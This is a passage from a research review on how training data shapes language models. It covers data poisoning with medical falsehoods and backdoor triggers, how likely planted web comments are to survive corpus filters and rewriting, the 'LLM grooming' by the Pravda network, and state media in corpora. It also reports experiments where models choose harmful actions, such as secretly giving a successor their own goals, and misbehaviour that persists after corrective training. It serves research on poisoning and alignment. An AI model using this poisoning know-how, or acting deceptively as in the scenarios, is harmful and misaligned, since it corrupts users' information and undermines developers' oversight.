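
Medical falsehoods are a harder test, because a large corpus already contains plenty of accurate text on the same subjects. Alber, Yang and colleagues from Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone published such a test in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the team planted medical misinformation as 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts then rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

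This is better evidence about contested claims than a gibberish backdoor at the same percentage, because the planted text competed with accurate text. The effect is also much smaller. An overall rise in harmful completions doesn't measure how often the model took the false side on any one question, and we can't tell from a single percentage whether the effect would hold in a larger corpus.

Alber and colleagues also proposed a way to catch the falsehoods after training. Their check compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about one in five of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. The check works without finding the planted documents, but it needs a trusted database to compare against, and no database could settle a question such as whether childcare should be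 free.

### How many documents change a factual belief

Experiments on finished assistants suggest that it often takes thousands of documents to implant a single false claim. Slocum and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents per claim. The model usually began to adopt a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is 8 to 40 times as many documents as Souly's 250, although the models and training methods were very different.

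All of Slocum's documents supported the false claim, so the claim's share of the new text on its topic stayed at 100% and only the number of documents changed. Adding documents kept helping the model learn blatant falsehoods after it had already learned the plausible ones. The probability the model gave the false version before training explained nearly 60% of the variation in success on most tests. This fits the idea that planted text has to outweigh what the model learned earlier, but it could also mean that some claims are easier to learn.

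Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer unique documents, repeating each one more often. For the more plausible claims, this worked just as well. But for one blatant falsehood, cutting the number of unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the model's rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

Sutradhar and Roger found some effect from far fewer documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents for each. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Most of the gain came within the first 100 documents, but the model still rejected most of the false facts after 500. The two studies used different models and tests, so their thresholds aren't directly comparable.

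### Real posts about the Australian bushfires

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires. The posts, from January 2020, claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over allegedly deliberate fires. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each.

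They then asked each model 12 questions, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing. Models trained on the false posts wrote of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for models trained on the corrected posts and one for those trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 questions never mentioned arson, but they produced 13 of the 15 false answers. The number of false answers ranged from two to eight out of 12 between runs.

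The training data contained only 100 passages from the posts, and Souly's gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents. But the posts supplied 1.76% of the tokens in a short, late stage of training, at least 500 times the share that Souly's 250 documents had in pretraining, so the result doesn't show that 100 passages would have any effect in a full pretraining corpus.

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others said police had arrested 133, 18 or 13 people. To find out which part of the posts caused the false answers, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers when the number in the passage was correct (24) and 66.7% when it was 183. Passages that described the charges accurately led to none, even when the number was wrong. Searching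 the training data for the false number would therefore miss documents that give the correct number but still lead to false claims.

### When a direct question misses the effect

How much planted text is enough also depends on the test. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In a guessing game, the models then answered questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick the capital from eight cities.

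The models chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements did. Accuracy could fall by much more than that, because a mixture of true and false answers often pointed to a third city. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 61.7%.

Smaller amounts of planted text had effects that did not show up in direct questions. After training on 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen2.5 models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 games in which the next larger model did.

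## What filtering and later training remove

Researchers who poison a model usually add their text directly to its training data. An ordinary web page reaches a model only if a crawler downloads it and it passes a series of filters. Post-training may then change what the model learned from it.

### From web page to training text

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically downloaded web pages. *ReScraper* (2026) describes the usual next steps. An extractor separates each page's main text from its menus, adverts and templates. Fixed rules discard pages that are in the wrong language, are unusually short or long, contain too many symbols, or repeat themselves. Deduplication removes copies. A trained classifier then scores the quality of the remaining text, and some developers also have a language model rewrite it.

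*Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found that changing the text extractor changed which pages survived the same filters. A page about a dispute may therefore be in one developer's corpus but not another's because of a technical choice unrelated to what the page claims.

Filters remove nonsense well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested pages of machine-generated gibberish that some websites serve to trap crawlers, and every text pipeline in the study discarded almost all of them. Fluent false claims are harder to catch, because these filters look at the form of a page and don't check whether it is true.

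### Text in public comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment added to a random web page would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{extractor keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

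In a scan of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. To avoid posting on real websites, Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments survive extraction and filtering by replacing the comments in saved copies of pages with their own text. The extractor kept 71.9% of these comments. The filters used for Olmo 3 then removed most of the pages: 28.8% passed the fixed rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Multiplying the five rates gives about 0.13% as the share of crawled pages with comments that survive both steps, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

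Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 corpus, which they put at 0.067% of documents. But 0.13% is the chance that one attempt to add a comment succeeds, so comments would reach that level only if someone tried to add them to every page in the crawl. It is also a fraction of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's share is a fraction of the documents that remain after filtering.

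The first probability may also be too high. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 23% let people comment without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the chance of inclusion to about 0.03%.

Among pages whose comments the extractor kept, those with planted comments passed the filters almost as often as those with their original comments (5.5% versus 7.2%). The filters score whole documents, and a short comment changes a page's score very little. One test comment passed every filter even though it claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Ordinary readers' opinions can enter a corpus the same way, in the same document as the article they respond to.

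Adverts almost never get into pretraining data from web crawls. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl and found no advertising text, because automated adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which the crawler doesn't do.

### What survives rewriting

Graf and colleagues planted different kinds of text in pages, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia to see what such rewriting removes.

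| Planted text | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger string for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of a question | 1.0% |

Rewriting is a much better defence against backdoors than against slanted claims, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve a page's meaning, including its claims.

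Rewriting might even give some claims more influence, because it turns informal comments into the kind of formal prose that Li's models favoured. Graf and colleagues didn't test this, as they trained no models on the rewritten pages.

### How instruction tuning weakens a planted preference

Graf and colleagues then took their models that had planted product preferences and fine-tuned them on chat and safety dialogues that contained no planted text. The table shows the shift towards the planted side before and after this fine-tuning, in percentage points relative to clean models, for models whose pretraining tokens were 0.1% planted text.

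| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

In the largest model, the amount of planted text hardly mattered after fine-tuning. The shift was 2.3 points at 0.001% of tokens, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%. Shifts this small may be noise, since the clean models' scores ranged from 51.3% to 56.5% across sizes. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a dialogue, the shift in the largest model disappeared (−0.3 points).

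Post-training doesn't remove such preferences from every larger model, since those that Zhang and colleagues planted survived it.

### Text about AI, added early or late

In *Alignment Pretraining*, a larger experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. The web contains many stories and papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model could learn to predict such behaviour from itself. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text in a final stage called midtraining.

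For one model, researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.30% of the pretraining data. For others, they kept the original data and added invented news articles, papers and stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose the safe option in one set of documents and the harmful option in the other. The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

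Tice and colleagues then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own goals. The table shows how often models chose the harmful action in the 2,671 scenarios that the added documents covered.

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
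|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Safe examples added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Safe examples added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Safe examples added after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Harmful examples added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Harmful examples added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Harmful examples added after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

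Before post-training, examples added late in training had the largest effect, although they totaled about 500 million tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for examples added throughout training. Late text also had a quick effect in experiments by Churina and colleagues, whose models began to change their answers after about 100,000 tokens of false statements.

After post-training, the model with safe examples throughout did best. It was well ahead of the model that had them only in midtraining, but only 2 points ahead of the model that had them at the very end, a gap about as large as the uncertainty from prompt wording. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, these two were practically tied, at 9.3% and 9.4% (lower is better). When Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison on data with most discussion of AI removed, adding the examples at the end worked better,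 at 11.9% against 15.6%. They trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs could also explain some of these gaps.

Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the effects of timing. The model with safe examples throughout training also saw about ten times as many of them, which may fully explain its lead. Early exposure might also have longer-lasting effects. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviour from pretraining was especially hard to remove later. But examples added after midtraining had longer-lasting effects than those added during it, so earlier exposure does not always last longer.

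Adding the harmful examples throughout training made the finished assistant choose the harmful action less often than the model trained on unchanged data, while adding them late made it do so more often. The reason is unclear, but Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

More of the effect survived post-training in Tice's experiment than in Graf's. The gap between the model with safe examples throughout and the one with unchanged data fell from 35.5 to 21.7 points, so about 61% remained, compared with 14% in Graf's largest model. Tice's added text was also a much larger share of the corpus, ten times the highest share Graf tested. Tice's post-training focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and included little about the deception and power-seeking covered by the test. Post-training on those subjects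 might have removed more of the effect.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same kind of documents on models similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After midtraining on about 340 million tokens of safe or harmful examples, the models were trained in maths, coding and reasoning, but received no safety training. They still differed in the expected direction on Tice's scenarios, though by less. On realistic tests of AI agents, neither differed significantly from a model not trained on the documents.

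On chat tests, models trained with either kind of example behaved as well as or better than the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests the documents may have worked by making the subject of AI safety more prominent, whichever side they took. If that also happens with political disputes, extra text on a subject could change how a model handles it without moving the model towards the side the text supports.

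### Stances that post-training creates

Post-training can also give a model a stance it didn't have before. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at many points during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, on 11 subjects and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early, and the choice of examples determined the direction. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers. The model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the share of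 neutral answers rose by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation, the next step, usually changes little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets express similar values. But in their own tests on climate change, two of the three methods raised the share of supportive answers by 20 and 27 points. Preference optimisation also changed the models' stances when they built a dataset in which the better and worse answers took different sides.

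Models can amplify small imbalances in post-training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the examples gave one group's answer. On the questions covered in training, the models gave the more common side's answer more often than the examples did. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, for instance, the model would typically give that answer to more than 70% of the questions.

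This amplification differs from the way decoding exaggerates a majority, since Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they used the models' full probabilities instead of only the most likely answer. The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. On questions the training didn't cover, answers shifted in the same direction but by less.

How well further training corrected an unwanted stance depended on the method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly balanced answers brought every model close to an even split. Direct preference optimisation on the same data left models close to where they started, so strongly one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance with any mixture of answers.

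Post-training data can pass on a stance on a subject it never mentions. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated models answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering maths, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the opinionated models' political, religious and educational leanings.

### Whether the earlier stance is gone

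When post-training reduces the effect of planted text, the model may have lost what it learned or may only have stopped showing it in ordinary chat. Graf's results fit either explanation, because the experiment measured only which completion was more probable under the fine-tuned models.

Models keep some trace of individual documents after later training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared OLMo 2 models that had trained on particular documents with models that had not. For documents that appeared once, nine-tenths of the raw statistical trace remained after the full post-training process. It became harder to tell seen documents from unseen ones, as the advantage over guessing fell to 74% of its earlier level. Such a trace doesn't necessarily affect the model's answers.

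A model can also retain a principle but stop acting on it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fairness charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer.

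When the methods later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still recited the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew.

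A few fine-tuning examples can outweigh a large amount of earlier training text that they directly contradict. When the two agree, the earlier text can add to the effect of fine-tuning. Anthropic found that documents explaining how a model should behave did this at every amount of fine-tuning tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. A few post-training answers about a particular war could matter more than thousands of web pages about it, but the web pages might still affect what the model says about disputes that post-training never covers.

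Changing the prompt sometimes brings back behaviour that post-training seemed to remove. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took GPT models that had learned to misbehave in earlier fine-tuning and trained them further on helpful and harmless answers. With more of this data, the models misbehaved less often in standard tests, but they still misbehaved when the prompt set up a coding task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar finding by researchers at Anthropic, whose model behaved safely in chat after corrective training but still misbehaved as an agent.

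Gaber's small models transferred little between languages, so post-training in English might likewise leave answers in Arabic largely unchanged. In large models, those answers would probably change more.

Further training can also undo post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites theoretical work by Ji and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning pulls aligned models back towards what they learned in pretraining. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data could erase a trained behaviour without reducing the model's general ability. The behaviour lasted better if the model had trained on documents about it before the original fine-tuning.

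Liu and colleagues found signs of a political preference that prompts didn't reveal. In some models, later stages of post-training had reversed the preference from the first stage. Prompts that endorsed or demanded the original side's answers changed only 1–6% of these models' answers on average. But after three stages of post-training, a little more fine-tuning towards the original side switched 62–83%. The same treatment switched only 25–28% of answers to the other side in models that had kept one preference throughout. The gap was smaller after two stages. The original preference came from fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to stances from pretraining.

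These experiments suggest that post-training often hides a strong influence without fully removing it. They leave open what happens to weak influences, such as the preference that fell from 19 points to 2.6 in Graf's largest model. Graf and colleagues didn't try to recover that preference through different prompts or further training. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the finished poisoned and clean models on the same small set of texts favouring the planted side and checking whether the poisoned model shifts faster.

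## State media in training data

State-run news gets into training data through ordinary web crawling, without anyone planting it there. Governments publish it for readers at home and abroad, usually without a paywall. In six linked studies published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues traced such text from a web corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. Five of the studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 countries.

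The studies focus on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, wherever it is republished. For China, the researchers combined 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022, which earlier work had traced to central government scripts, with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries approved news.

### State phrasing in Chinese web pages

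The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared documents by their five-word sequences, using cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here *a_i* and *b_i* are the number of times sequence *i* appears in each document. Two documents with 500 different sequences each, 100 of them shared, would score 0.2, which was the cut-off for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, text had been copied from one document to the other or from a common source, and the other judged that this was true of 94.8%.

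About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents. The ten websites with the most matches together supplied about 21,000 matches, or 0.7% of the total, and included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. A list of blocked domains would therefore miss most of this text.

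Most matched pages share only some passages with the state-coordinated articles. Waight and colleagues think the overlap comes mainly from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, and less from reprints of scripted articles. A match therefore shows shared wording but doesn't prove that the page takes the government's side. The 3.28–23.98% range includes pages that take no side, so it isn't the share of pages on a topic that support the government.

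The paper also reports that matches were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but the researchers identified the matches by copied text and the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of documents, so the like-for-like ratio is about 12.

### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of it in the models' output. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something close to the last ten. The GPT and Claude models they tested did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web pages.

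To check whether official slogans are simply easy to guess, the researchers counted how many different ways each opening continued in CulturaX. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the official phrases should have been harder to guess.

Some of the phrases were slogans, such as a call to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses", and a model could have learned these from any page that quoted them. The models also reproduced some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted articles, which is better evidence that they were trained on the articles themselves.

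### Further training on scripted news

A model can memorise text without its opinions being affected, so in the third study Waight and colleagues tested the effect directly. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained scripted news, and the second contained unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. The third was a random sample of CulturaX from which they had removed anything that resembled state-coordinated text.

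They then fine-tuned each version on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, and asked it in Chinese 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. The version further trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the 6,400 examples contained no more than 3.3 million tokens.

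All three sets made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 64,000 examples, the models' answers to one question differed widely.

| Further training | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, China's socialist system is a form of democracy |
| Unscripted news | No, the political system is a hybrid |
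| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party |

Individual answers didn't always follow this order. When asked whether local elections were fair, the model trained on general web text answered yes and wrongly described a multi-party system, while the model trained on unscripted news listed several problems.

Some of the shift comes from training on Chinese of almost any kind, because general Chinese web text also caused a shift. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is harder to interpret. State-controlled newspapers published both, so the gap excludes any influence the two kinds of article share. But the articles were matched by topic only within categories as broad as "local politics", so part of the gap may come from scripted articles containing more about national leaders.

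The effect was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the training documents. It also appeared in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers shifted too. Answers about other countries changed much less. The main results held in Llama 3.1 8B, but translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese weakened the effect.

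That last result matters because commercial developers presumably include Chinese in post-training. The 6,400 examples are also a poor guide to how much text a commercial model would need, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before the new articles and saw them at the end of training, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge both points and present the experiment as a demonstration of a plausible mechanism.

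### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese training text affects Chinese answers most, commercial models should be more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese. The researchers tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator or whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, then asked nine research assistants which answer was more positive.

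The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time when it wasn't. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure for questions about China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

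These win rates don't measure how far apart the answers were. Who develops a model matters too. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts in the two languages.

The fifth study repeated the test with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. The questions came from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations, and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers estimated that 1.7% of Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a question or task about Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so a slanted answer might end up in text that other people read.

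### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last study compared countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

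In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

Some languages might make a model more positive about everything, so the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. The original pattern mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, although Claude Sonnet was an exception with Chinese. Other measures of press freedom gave similar results.

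### Rival explanations

These checks don't rule out every other explanation. Countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth, type of government and how much their citizens write online. People there may be more favourable to their governments, or may avoid criticising them in public. Censorship makes the effect of state media especially hard to isolate, because it removes critical text from the web without adding any state-scripted news. With 37 countries, no statistical adjustment could convincingly separate all of these influences.

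The model may also use the language of a question to infer who is writing. If it learns types of author, as Joshi and colleagues proposed, a question in Chinese would make it more likely to answer as a typical Chinese writer would. State media would then be only one of the sources in the training data that shaped the answer.

Post-training could also contribute if it makes answers about politics more cautious mainly in English. The slant would then come from state media, and uneven post-training would explain why it shows more in one language than another.

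Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. They add that their two collections capture only part of what the Chinese state influences, so their match rates are probably too low. Developers could hide the difference between languages, for example by translating every question into English first, but this wouldn't remove the influence of the training data.

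There is strong evidence that training data contains Chinese state phrasing and that such text can change what a model says. The size of its effect on commercial models is unknown, because nobody outside the companies can retrain one without it. Most of the models tested are also old. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues report that their results replicate on the newest models available at publication for the tests of memorised phrases, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the 37-country audit. The training experiment, the only direct test of cause and effect, used only the two Llama models.

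### State media in 114 languages

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much state media appears in training data in other languages. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, holds 118 million articles from 136 countries, taken from two open training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They identified the articles by web address, using a database that rates how much each government controls its outlets. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media.

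The table gives state media's share of the pages in several languages. The last column multiplies that share by the proportion from controlled outlets.

| Language | All state media | Controlled outlets only |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |

State media makes up the largest share of pages in languages with little other text. Russian and Chinese have far more state media pages than Uyghur does, but state media makes up only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones. Waight's team expects state influence to be strongest in languages that have little training text and few speakers outside one country, as several in the table do. A high share doesn't necessarily favour a single government, because the controlled outlets include Voice of America and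 Radio Free Europe, which the US government funds.

Li and colleagues' figure of 0.2% for Chinese is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight's team found. The two teams used different corpora and methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight's team counted official wording wherever it appeared. Counts by web address could therefore be far too low in other languages where official text circulates widely.

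For English, Li and colleagues report that controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, while state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets therefore grew only from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%. Much of the rise in their share of state media pages came after late 2024, when many independent publishers blocked web crawlers and most controlled ones didn't.

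These figures also depend on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and the database had just reclassified the US broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

More recent models also answer differently by language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war, ten with a pro-Russian framing and ten with a pro-Ukrainian one. Each model answered ten times in each of 112 languages. The balance score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and can range from −100 to 100.

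The balance favoured Ukraine in every language. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. When Chupilkin assigned the scores to countries by their official languages, the average was −47.9. The Russian score is close to that average, so most of its gap with Ukrainian comes from how strongly the Ukrainian answers favour Ukraine. One wouldn't expect this if Russian state media dominated what models learn from Russian text.

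The scores follow real political divisions. Languages with relatively pro-Russian scores tend to be those of countries where more people view Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). These countries also tend to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 between score and aid across 41 donors). The correlation with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38.

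Some of the variation may come from poor language skills. The score closest to zero, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. Confused answers pull a score towards zero, which on this measure looks like a shift towards Russia. Poor language skills can't explain the scores for Russian or Mandarin. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in training data may contribute to the pattern, but didn't examine any training data. Ordinary public opinion could produce the same correlations.

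### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, may have been built for machines to read, whereas Chinese state media mostly addresses human readers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports that a French government agency exposed more than 190 of these pro-Russian sites in February 2024 and that they published over 3.6 million articles that year. The apparent strategy, which researchers have called "LLM grooming", is to flood the web with text so that it enters training data or the search results that chatbots use.

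In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A follow-up, NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), reported that chatbots failed to counter such claims 24% of the time, including cases in which they didn't answer.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the 33% figure. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers toward the figure even though they had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, run from Britain and Switzerland, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and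 four did both.

Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, and they appeared in answers to narrow questions. Five prompts came from NewsGuard and produced 14 citations. Another five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, on subjects such as biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced the other 20. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites because of data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover.

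The sample was small, entirely in English, and collected on a single day. Citing a Pravda site could still do harm when the answer didn't support the claim. Of the 30 such answers, about a third presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified the site as a source of disinformation.

Later audits have found higher rates. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71% of its 128. GDI chose subjects that mainstream outlets don't cover, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The think tank Demos tested claims from another sanctioned Russian outlet in 3,000 answers from five models. About one answer in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according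 to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

These results are compatible with Alyukov's, given the questions each study chose. Chatbots seldom repeat Kremlin claims that reliable outlets have covered, but often repeat those that nobody else has written about. Data voids and deliberate manipulation aren't really competing explanations, because a propagandist can look for a void, or create one by inventing a story, and then fill it.

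InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe sites that imitate Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages for Germany, intended to influence search engines and chatbots. They are evidence of the company's intentions but don't show that it changed any model's answers.

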